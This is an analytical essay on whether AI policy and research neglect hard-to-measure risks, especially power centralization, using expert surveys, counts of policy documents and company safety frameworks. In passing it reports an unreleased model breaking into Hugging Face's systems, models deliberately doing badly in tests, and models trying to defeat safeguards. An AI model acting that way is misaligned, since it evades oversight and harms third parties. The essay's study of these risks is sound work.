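### From genes to AI strategy

The free-riding problem applies quite directly to AI strategy. A researcher who studies how to prevent a coup by an automated army bears most of the loss if the study fails, while everyone in the field can build on it if it succeeds. Another capability test is the medium-value project, with a fairly predictable result that others will find useful. A field of sensible people who all care about the outcome could therefore still neglect the coup question.

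Competition might not correct this. In the model, competition works by making the popular project less rewarding for latecomers. But Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that papers reporting a scientific finding second still get about 79% as many citations as the paper that reported it first. If latecomers to capability testing get a similar share of credit, they have little reason to leave, even if each new test adds less to the field's knowledge than the last.

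People have more reason to explore when they can benefit from their discoveries for longer. In the worked example, adding a third period would make exploring worthwhile. Someone who explored would expect 9.3 in total, compared with 9 from staying with the known project, because they could use any discovery twice. A researcher with a long, secure job is in that position, while one on a short contract is closer to the two-period model. People who expect AI to transform the world very soon may also think they have little time to use the results of a long search.

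The model assumes that everyone can see what a project was worth as soon as someone has tried it, and this is where it least resembles AI strategy. A diamond is easy to recognise, and geneticists can eventually confirm that a gene causes a disease, but an excellent answer to the question of which values AI should serve might look no better than a mediocre one for decades. This weakens the case for exploring as well as the case for the known project. In the example, one person's search loses the group 1.1 and gains it an expected 3.5, but only if everyone recognises a high-value project when someone finds it. If they recognise it less than about 31% of the time, and otherwise go back to the known project, the search is no longer worthwhile. The genetics study would also be hard to repeat in AI strategy, because nobody has a score for how good each line of research turned out to be.

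The model also treats each project as separate. Defenders of capability testing could reply that its results will later help answer questions about power. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested a similar possibility in genetics. Scientists might reasonably keep studying a medium-value gene if such genes often proved to be breakthroughs for related diseases, but these genes rarely did. A gene of medium value for one disease was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to be high-value for a related disease than a gene with no known link to any related disease. For a gene of high value for the first disease, the difference was 23 points. Strategic questions may still be more closely connected than the genetics of related diseases, and the result for genes gives little guidance on whether they are.

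Finally, the model assumes accurate data, so a project that looks moderately valuable is. A capability test can accurately measure what an AI system can do and still leave people unsure how much the research improves humanity's prospects. If the research has little value, researchers may continue a project they would abandon if they knew that. Hoelzemann and colleagues expect the harm to be greater when data is imprecise or biased. Tranchero, one of the coauthors, separately studied companies that used large genetic studies to choose their investments, and found that about a third of the resources went to false leads. Companies without expertise in the area were especially likely to follow them. A drug company usually discovers a false lead eventually because the drug doesn't work, but strategy researchers may have to rely on expertise alone to recognize one.

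## Do the most serious AI risks get the least attention?

AI strategy researchers don't have the independent measures of importance that geneticists have, so the nearest substitute is to ask many experts how much harm each AI risk could do and compare their answers with how often each risk comes up.

Two recent projects use the same list of 24 risks, so their results can be compared. The list comes from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT database in which Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. One project asked experts to rate the risks, and the other counted how many laws and other policy documents cover each one. Together, the results give little support to the idea that the most serious risks generally get the least attention. Of the five risks that experts rate as most severe, four come up fairly often in policy documents, but the fifth, power centralization,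 hardly comes up at all.

### How experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and see one another's reasons in between. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew something about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

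Each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was in the next five years if governments and organisations carried on as usual. For example, an expert might put 5 points on negligible harm, 15 on minor, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. With the levels scored from 1 to 5, that gives an average severity of 3.45. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

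| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

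"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or by accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that companies or countries racing one another will release unsafe systems.

The differences between these five risks are too small to rank them with any confidence, but power centralization clearly belongs in the group. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns from the whole list, and 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Because that question went to everyone, the concern about power can't come only from specialists who think their own subject is important.

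The percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some panelists also put themselves forward, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Overestimation matters less for comparing risks, as long as it inflates all the ratings by about the same amount.

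A bias that affects some risks more than others would be a bigger problem. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their rating scale may make it easier to imagine security disasters than gradual social and economic change. If so, the experts have the same streetlight bias that their ratings are supposed to help detect. A risk like power centralization would then deserve a higher score than it got.

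The survey also leaves out much of what macrostrategy researchers care about. Its five-year horizon excludes worries about where civilisation will be in a century. Its top level of harm covers everything from a million deaths to human extinction, so an expert who feared extinction couldn't distinguish it from a terrible war. Of the three harder questions, only power centralization has a clear place on the list, and even that category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, a broader and more familiar concern than a small group seizing control. The list includes AI welfare, which is part of the question of values, but the scale of harms had no place for harm to AI systems, so the AI welfare rating isn't comparable with the others.

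### What policy documents cover

The counts come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to score how well about 1,000 of these documents cover each of the 24 risks. A document counts as covering a risk in detail only if it clearly describes measures against that risk, usually in at least a paragraph.

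The five risks that appear in the most documents are security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five that appear in the fewest are AI welfare, harm from AI systems interacting with one another, the devaluation of human work and creativity, power centralization, and environmental harm.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for the 684 US federal documents in the archive that date from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. The table below compares some of these figures with the experts' ratings. The last column is a judgement about how measurable each risk is, and others might judge differently.

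| Risk | Average severity | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail | Ease of measurement (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities | Outside the top five | 332 | 73 | Easy |
| Governance failure | Outside the top five | 267 | 107 | Hard |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 251 | 41 | Mixed |
| Loss of privacy | Outside the top five | 184 | 48 | Fairly easy |
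| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 | Mixed |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 123 | 40 | Fairly easy |
| False information | 3.44 | 91 | 25 | Fairly easy |
| Environmental harm | Outside the top five | 38 | 2 | Easy |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 21 | 1 | Hard |
| AI welfare | Not comparable | 0 | 0 | Hard |

(Weapons and cyberattacks have two possible figures because Hung and colleagues' appendix gives that category the description that belongs to fraud, and gives fraud the description that belongs to weapons.)

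The five most severe risks appear in an average of 120 to 129 documents each, compared with about 105 for the other 19. If we count only detailed coverage, the two groups are about the same, at 31 to 34 documents for the most severe risks and 33 or 34 for the rest. So coverage has almost no relationship with severity. That is a problem if documents ought to concentrate on the worst risks, but it doesn't match the streetlight worry, which predicts that the worst risks get the least coverage.

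Experts rate the risk of power centralization slightly higher than that of false information, yet false information appears in more than four times as many documents, and security vulnerabilities appear in almost 16 times as many. Only one federal document in six years covers measures against power centralization in any detail.

Some of this gap may exist because AGORA collects documents that deal directly with AI and usually excludes general laws that also apply to it. Many rules that stop people from gaining too much power are general ones, such as constitutional limits on the executive and laws against monopolies. Those laws may not be enough to deal with AI, but we can't judge that from a count of AI documents. Hung and colleagues make a similar point about finance and health care, where general regulation is already heavy.

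The count also gives a minor proposal that never became law the same weight as a major executive order. It therefore measures what officials and legislators wrote about, and is weak evidence of how well anyone is protected.

### Risks that don't fit the pattern

Risks that are easier to measure could still get more attention, even if more severe ones don't. Security vulnerabilities and privacy fit this idea well, since researchers can test whether an attack on a system succeeds or whether a model reveals personal data. Power centralization and AI welfare also fit, but several other risks don't.

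Environmental harm is one of the easiest AI risks to measure. Data centres have electricity meters, and engineers can estimate the emissions from a given amount of power. Yet it appears in only 38 of the 684 documents, and only two cover it in detail. The risk that AI will increase inequality and make jobs worse appears in 36, although governments have collected statistics on wages and employment for decades. (It is harder to work out how much of any change AI caused.)

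Finance is another case that streetlight bias doesn't easily explain. Experts gave the sector the highest possible median rating for vulnerability on 17 of the 24 risks, and banks and insurers produce enormous amounts of data. But only 93 federal documents mention finance, compared with 415 for national security and 392 for the rest of public administration. Hung and colleagues found that finance had the largest gap of any sector between experts' vulnerability ratings and how widely the documents cover it.

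The loss of human agency, meaning people handing over so many decisions to AI that they lose control of their lives, seems to break the pattern in the opposite direction. It is hard to measure, yet it appears in 64 documents, three times as many as power centralization. Governance failure is also hard to measure and appears in 267 documents, but it is a less clear example because that count is doubtful. A document should count only if it explains how oversight of AI could fail, not if it simply describes an oversight body. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the language model didn't understand the category well enough for anyone to conclude that it was among the most covered.

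Competitive dynamics is a partial exception. Some parts of it are measurable, such as how often companies release models, but it is hard to establish that a company skipped a safety check because of a rival. It is still the fourth most mentioned risk, though only 16% of the documents that mention it cover it in detail, compared with 44% for lack of transparency. Some of the mentions may also be mistakes, since a language model could misclassify a bill that only urges America to stay ahead of China as one about the dangers of racing.

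The attention given to dangerous capabilities counts against the claim that the field is studying the wrong risks. Experts rate these capabilities at least as severe as any other risk, and they are a main target of capability testing. Researchers who work on these tests are therefore measuring something that experts consider extremely important. A critic who calls this work a mistake would have to show that the field already has enough of it, or that the tests reveal too little about the actual danger.

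All of these comparisons depend on the reliability of the language model that classified the documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. Six documents is a small test, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation is still under way. The Initiative has already found that the model tends to report coverage that isn't there when a document contains a lot of language about governance. This error makes the high counts less trustworthy than the low ones. If the model has made it with power centralization, the true number is below 21.

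### The risks that would remain

The experts also rated each risk assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. On these ratings, attention seems to match seriousness less closely.

Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12% each, and power centralization and inequality were at 11% each. Three of these five appear in fewer than 40 federal documents. The chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7%, but that risk appears in 251 documents.

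If a risk would remain after ordinary measures, that doesn't necessarily mean policymakers neglect it or that it needs more work. It might remain because extra effort does little to reduce it, which would be a reason to spend the effort elsewhere. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts how tractable each risk was. They warn that the drop between the two scenarios is a poor guide to tractability, since a risk with a high starting figure has further to fall. The rating for environmental harm also depends on few people, because only 34 members of the panel claimed expertise in it.

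### A smaller set of documents from more places

Both the federal count and the wider archive lean heavily toward the United States. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) compared 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies, including the European Union's AI Act and the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. It scored each one from 0 to 3 on 29 risks. A 0 meant the document didn't mention the risk, and a 3 meant it contained specific provisions and a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64.

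Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories. Keeping AI systems aligned and under control had the highest average, at 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30. This agrees with the American figures, where risks from AI systems themselves get more coverage than most of AI's effects on society. Franklin points out that job losses can be measured but get little attention.

Some of his results fit less well with the view that policymakers ignore the hard questions. Long-term and existential risks averaged 0.67, well above economic risks. Governance and institutional risks, a category that includes AI companies gaining too much power or capturing their regulators, came second at 0.85. But all these averages are below 1, the score for mentioning a risk without doing anything about it, and a category average can hide a specific risk that nobody covers.

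The company frameworks show the sharpest contrast. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's both scored 2.3 on alignment and control, versus 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. On economic risks, Anthropic's scored 0.3 and DeepMind's scored 0. As Franklin says, no company is likely to write binding rules about its own market power. He scored everything himself and chose the documents partly for their relevance to advanced AI, so his exact numbers matter less than large differences like the gap between these companies' alignment and economic scores.

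### What researchers work on

Policy documents show what governments and companies write about, but strategy researchers might divide their time quite differently. The Delphi study gives a rough idea of how they divide it, because its panel members listed the risks they had expertise in.

Lack of transparency had the most experts, 163 of the 272, followed by governance failure with 155. Four of the five most severe risks ranked 16th to 19th out of 24: weapons and cyberattacks (84 experts), power centralization (80), false information (71) and competitive dynamics (68). The fifth, dangerous capabilities, had 120. On average, the five most severe risks had 85 experts each and the other 19 had 99.

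The most serious risks seem to get a little less attention from this group than the rest, but the gap for power centralization is much smaller than in the federal documents. Dangerous capabilities have 1.5 times as many experts as power centralization, but appear in almost six times as many documents. The most striking difference is for harm from interacting AI systems, which only nine documents mention even though 109 panel members claimed expertise in it.

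Expertise on the panel doesn't closely follow ease of measurement either. Loss of human agency had 127 experts, and environmental harm had the fewest. These figures are a crude guide to research effort, though. Panelists judged their own expertise and claimed it in about eight areas on average, so someone who has written one article on power counts as much as someone who has spent ten years studying it. Saeri and colleagues also tried to recruit people with varied backgrounds, which would make the panel more evenly spread than the field.

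Counting papers avoids some of these problems. Strauss and colleagues found that 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities were about safety and reliability. The companies' work concentrated on topics that matter before a system is released, mainly alignment and testing. They paid less attention to what happens once people are using the system, including its effects in areas such as health care and finance.

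The imbalance is clear, but it only partly fits the streetlight explanation. Researchers could measure many of the neglected topics, such as how often a medical chatbot misleads its users, if they had the right data. AI companies hold most of that data, and Strauss and colleagues want them to give outsiders more access. The study also mostly covers technical work. A company that published nothing about the concentration of power might simply consider the topic someone else's responsibility.

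A survey of technical research priorities comes closer to showing that experts prefer measurable work. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Most of the ten areas ranked most promising involved better tests of dangerous capabilities, and forecasting AI capabilities ranked first. More theoretical work tended to rank lower.

However, the specialists were rating tractability as well as importance, so they may have been right to favor areas that are easy to measure. The list also contained only technical areas, so they couldn't say that research on military coups deserved more effort than another test of hacking skills.

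The most relevant evidence would be a count of how much AI strategy research concerns measurable questions, but nobody appears to have made one. MIT's AI Risk Navigator, which Michaels, Saeri and Slattery describe in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026), lets users see published risks, real incidents and policy documents for each category side by side. It is useful for finding neglected categories, but how often a risk appears in published lists isn't a measure of how many people are working on it. Michaels and colleagues also warn against comparing the datasets too directly. For example, each incident counts toward only one category, even if it involved several.

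A proper count would have to include blog posts and reports as well as journal articles, because much macrostrategy work is never published in journals. It would also need to weight each piece by effort, since a short post can take an afternoon and a report a year. Because so few people work on macrostrategy, the results could change noticeably if a single organisation changed its agenda.

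## Is measurability the reason some AI risks are left out?

Counts of documents and experts can show that a risk gets little attention, but not why. Cases where people left something out and gave a reason are better evidence. Some of these people said the risk was too hard to measure, but others dropped topics that are fairly easy to measure.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest case, because it makes measurability an explicit condition. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

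- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could undo it.

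Three "tracked categories" meet all five: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI speeding up AI research. OpenAI measures these before it releases a powerful new model. If a model reaches the "high" threshold, the company can't release it without adequate safeguards. A model that reaches the "critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development.

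Tracking a risk can therefore slow a developer's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. One unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that another, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

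Five other capabilities are "research categories". They include acting for long periods without human direction, surviving and spreading without human help, and deliberately doing badly in tests. They don't meet the criteria, but OpenAI thinks they could contribute to severe harm and promises to work on better tests for them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework, describes the tracked categories as areas "where we have mature evaluations". So measurability partly determines which risks get the strictest rules, although OpenAI is also working to make some of the others measurable.

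The reasons for excluding particular risks vary. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without access to classified information. Official secrecy makes this risk hard to measure. The company also pointed to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It put two kinds of autonomy on the research list because its accounts of how they would cause harm weren't mature enough.

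Persuasion is on neither list, although OpenAI used to track and measure it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. OpenAI says that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion doesn't fit criteria written for severe harm. It doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails, but its explanation suggests the reason was severity more than measurability.

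Measurability may still have played a part, because a test score alone can't show that a risk meets the criterion. A test can show that a chatbot changes people's minds in conversation, but it is much harder to show that a higher score means a greater potential for thousands of deaths. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI similarly said that persuasion was difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of weapons or cyberattacks.

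Power concentration isn't on either list, and it would probably fail the measurability criterion, because no test of a model's abilities closely tracks the chance that somebody will use it to take over a country. But removing that criterion might not put power concentration on the tracked list. A coup could succeed with few deaths and little economic damage, and so not count as severe. The definition of harm itself favors what is measurable, since deaths and dollars are easier to count than lost political freedom. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. That aim is reasonable, but a different definition of harm could also have served it.

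The criteria seem to have stayed in place until at least September 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The changes OpenAI announced that month concern monitoring, alignment and security, not which risks to track. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework when it declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the critical threshold.

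Some of the new monitoring looks for attempts by models to defeat safeguards, a risk the framework treats as a research category. An incident can evidently bring a risk more attention before the risk meets the criteria.

### A risk that the law brought back

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers the same four risks as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. (Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act.) Harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, so it is close to what OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier.

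The main difference between April 2025, when OpenAI dropped persuasion, and the time it brought manipulation back was the law. In April, the latest draft of the EU code had made checks for disinformation voluntary, and some members of the European Parliament were complaining about it, according to Goldman and Kahn. The final code named harmful manipulation as a risk that companies have to assess. Better measurement doesn't explain OpenAI's change, since the company says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before.

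Measurability seems to have affected how thoroughly OpenAI covered manipulation. Its document describes three levels of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has only a short paragraph on manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory". OpenAI explains this by saying that manipulation is a new area of systemic risk, which is odd because the company had already scored its models on persuasion.

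Google DeepMind faced the same measurement problem, but in September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, which it says is designed to address risks "in proportion to their severity" (Google DeepMind, 2025). So the difficulty of measuring manipulation didn't force the company to leave it out. But the final EU code had come out in July, so the law may also explain Google's decision.

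### A survey with no place for AI welfare

Saeri and colleagues asked the AI experts in their Delphi survey to rate the risk to AI welfare, but left the result out of their main chart because their severity scale did not fit that risk. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, economic loss and damage to institutions, but not harm to AI systems. The instructions told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view of how important the risk was.

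Leaving those ratings off the chart was sensible, but anyone who looks only at the chart won't learn that the survey asked about AI welfare.

It is less clear that the scale left out AI systems because harm to them is hard to measure. The scale did include some things that are hard to count, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", one of its examples of a catastrophe. Its designers could have described mass suffering among AI systems in a similar way. Saeri and colleagues based the scale on the earlier frameworks for classifying harm that they considered the best available. They acknowledge that it had no direct place for harm to animals either, although there are established ways of studying animal suffering. An assumption about whose suffering counts may explain the omission better than measurability does.

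The scale may also have understated the danger of power concentration. It put authoritarian lock-in at the same level as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues say more than 100 million deaths might be a closer equivalent.

### What the safety reports dropped

The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific review by independent experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its early editions covered the concentration of power, mostly as a market problem. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that AI could centralise decisions in a few companies more than ever before, and that companies or governments could use it for "manipulation, persuasion and control".

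The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept a section on market concentration and "single points of failure", meaning that many banks or hospitals could fail together if they relied on the same model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that edition, lists this as one of six systemic risks, along with labour markets, the global divide in AI research, the environment, privacy and copyright.

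The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), kept a section on only one of the earlier systemic risks, labour markets, and added one on threats to human autonomy. The table shows which risks have their own section in each edition and which ones the EU code names.

| Risk | 2025 report | 2026 report | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
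| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labour markets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human autonomy | No | Yes | No |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Yes | No | No |
| Global divide in AI research | Yes | No | No |
| Bias | Yes | No | No |
| Environment | Yes | No | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No | No |
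| Copyright | Yes | No | No |

(The reports and the code use the word "systemic" differently. In the reports it refers to risks from the widespread use of AI across society, and in EU law to risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The table therefore covers more than the risks that the reports call systemic. The code also expects companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names.)

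Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, and to focus on the areas that scientists understand least. Focusing on the least understood areas is nearly the opposite of streetlight bias. They dropped the sections on privacy and the environment, which have plenty of data, and added one on human autonomy, which is hard to define, let alone measure.

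That explanation doesn't fit market concentration very well. If advanced AI gives a few people new ways to control everyone else, the danger arises at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of issues outside the narrower scope, but it doesn't mention market concentration. India's technology minister even writes in a foreword that the edition reviews "concentration of power". Bengio and colleagues give no separate reason for dropping the section.

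Measurability isn't a convincing reason either. Market shares are fairly easy to count, and the 2025 edition reported that a few companies dominated. It also covered single points of failure, even though it said they were hard to assess because nobody could reliably predict how a failure would spread. The writers must have known about the wider problem of power, since two of them, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, came from Forethought, whose research agenda includes power concentration.

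### Computing power as a stand-in

Measurability can also determine how lawmakers write a rule, even when it isn't the reason they chose to regulate that risk. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Lawmakers mostly care about what a model can do, but they use the amount of computation as a proxy because it can be counted.

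A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

That is just below California's threshold. With 35 trillion tokens, the same model would be just above it. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

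The proxy becomes less reliable as developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Soon after that, an equally capable model would fall below the EU's threshold too.

Capable models already fall far below these thresholds. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which did about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Bengio and colleagues also note that recent improvements have come increasingly from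 extra training after the main run and from letting models do more computation when people use them. A count of training operations misses the computation done during use.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend compute thresholds. They agree that computation can be a poor proxy for risk, but argue that it may be the only workable one until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. They also distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as a duty to register a model with the government. If a registration threshold is badly placed, they say, some companies will have to do unnecessary paperwork, a tiny burden compared with the risks of AI.

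This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, but a threshold can also miss powerful ones, as DeepSeek's V3 illustrates. The government may then never get the information that registration was supposed to provide. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by setting the threshold lower, as the EU did, or by letting officials add models that fall below it, which the AI Act also allows.

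Companies can avoid using compute as a proxy more easily than governments can. OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. The framework applies to any new release that could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds, and a group of company leaders decides unclear cases. This test is closer to what matters, but outsiders would find it harder to check. Measurability is a legitimate reason to use a proxy in a law that has to bind companies that would rather not comply.

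### How much evidence to demand

Some people in debates about AI regulation say openly that a lack of data is a reason to set a risk aside. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, and wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call estimates of the probability of a disaster from human-level AI meaningless, because no past data exists to calibrate them.

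Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues took a more limited position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. They also called for research on how much AI adds to existing risks, and for a plan matching policies to circumstances.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is itself biased, so a policy that waits for it will systematically neglect some risks. In one of their examples, developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people. The same model still shows subtler biases in the words and ideas it associates with different groups, and these are harder to detect. The example illustrates how an easily measured harm can get fixed before a less visible one. Researchers did measure the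 subtler biases, though this took more work.

Their other main argument is about harms without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and they say the successful flights helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A record without disasters could mislead people about AI in the same way. But the engineers knew what a shuttle accident would look like. For some AI risks, people disagree about whether the disaster is possible, and in those cases a long run of safety should make them somewhat less worried.

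Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They point out that five of the seventeen people behind the 2024 article had industry ties that it didn't disclose. (According to a note added later, several had affiliations that the article didn't list.) Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The historical comparison also supports commercial interest as a rival explanation, because tobacco companies fought the findings on smoking even though researchers could measure the harm.

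The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules on what developers may do. They object mainly to delaying rules that would make companies disclose information, because those rules would produce the missing evidence. In 2025, Bommasani and a larger group argued in *Science* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. Casper and Bommasani both later joined the writing group of the 2026 safety report.

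Newsom's later decisions fit this partial agreement. In 2025 he signed California's current law on frontier AI, which mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Lawmakers can pass such rules without first proving how large a risk is, but companies still have to know which risks to report on. The law defines a catastrophe largely by deaths and property damage, so a small group could gain a great deal of power without meeting that definition.

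### Other reasons for the gaps

Company interests could explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks. Before April 2025, the company said it wouldn't release a model rated above medium risk. Its models had already reached medium for persuasion, so a rise of one level could have blocked a release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that one had to wonder whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". But the revision that dropped persuasion also allowed the company to release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, so keeping persuasion on the list needn't have stopped a release. OpenAI also kept cybersecurity on the list, and this later contributed to a costly pause.

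Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, suggested to the same reporters that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. This is close to the company's published reasons, which can't show whether it believed them, wanted to avoid a commercial problem, or both.

The safety report may have avoided the subject of power because it is politically sensitive. Governments nominate the report's advisers, and some governments might not welcome a discussion of how leaders could use AI to escape checks on their authority. But the advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The section that disappeared was also mainly about companies, and the Indian minister's foreword suggests that at least one government was comfortable with the topic.

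The age of a topic is harder to separate from measurability, because good tests take time to build. A topic's newness could explain why OpenAI has no thresholds for models deliberately doing badly in tests, which researchers have only recently begun to study. It is a poor explanation for persuasion and nuclear weapons, which people have studied for decades. If OpenAI starts tracking one of its research categories soon after a reliable test appears, without a new law or a serious incident prompting the change, the lack of a reliable test was probably why it didn't track that category earlier.

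## What can and cannot be measured about AI and the concentration of power?

Researchers can't directly measure the risk that AI will help a small group take power, but they can measure related factors, such as who makes the most advanced AI chips and how readily people let a chatbot decide for them. Inferring the risk from those measurements is harder.

### How neglected the question is

Rose Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk, and even fewer who did so full time. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the AI safety field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers that year. If "a few dozen" meant 40 people, all working full time, they would be less than 4% of that total.

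Many more people study power in general. Political scientists study coups, competition lawyers study monopolies, and much of the work of courts and legislatures is meant to stop anyone from gaining too much power. This may be why 80 members of the Delphi panel, which rated power centralization among the most severe AI risks, claimed expertise in it. How neglected the question is therefore depends on how much of this knowledge will still apply once AI can replace soldiers and officials.

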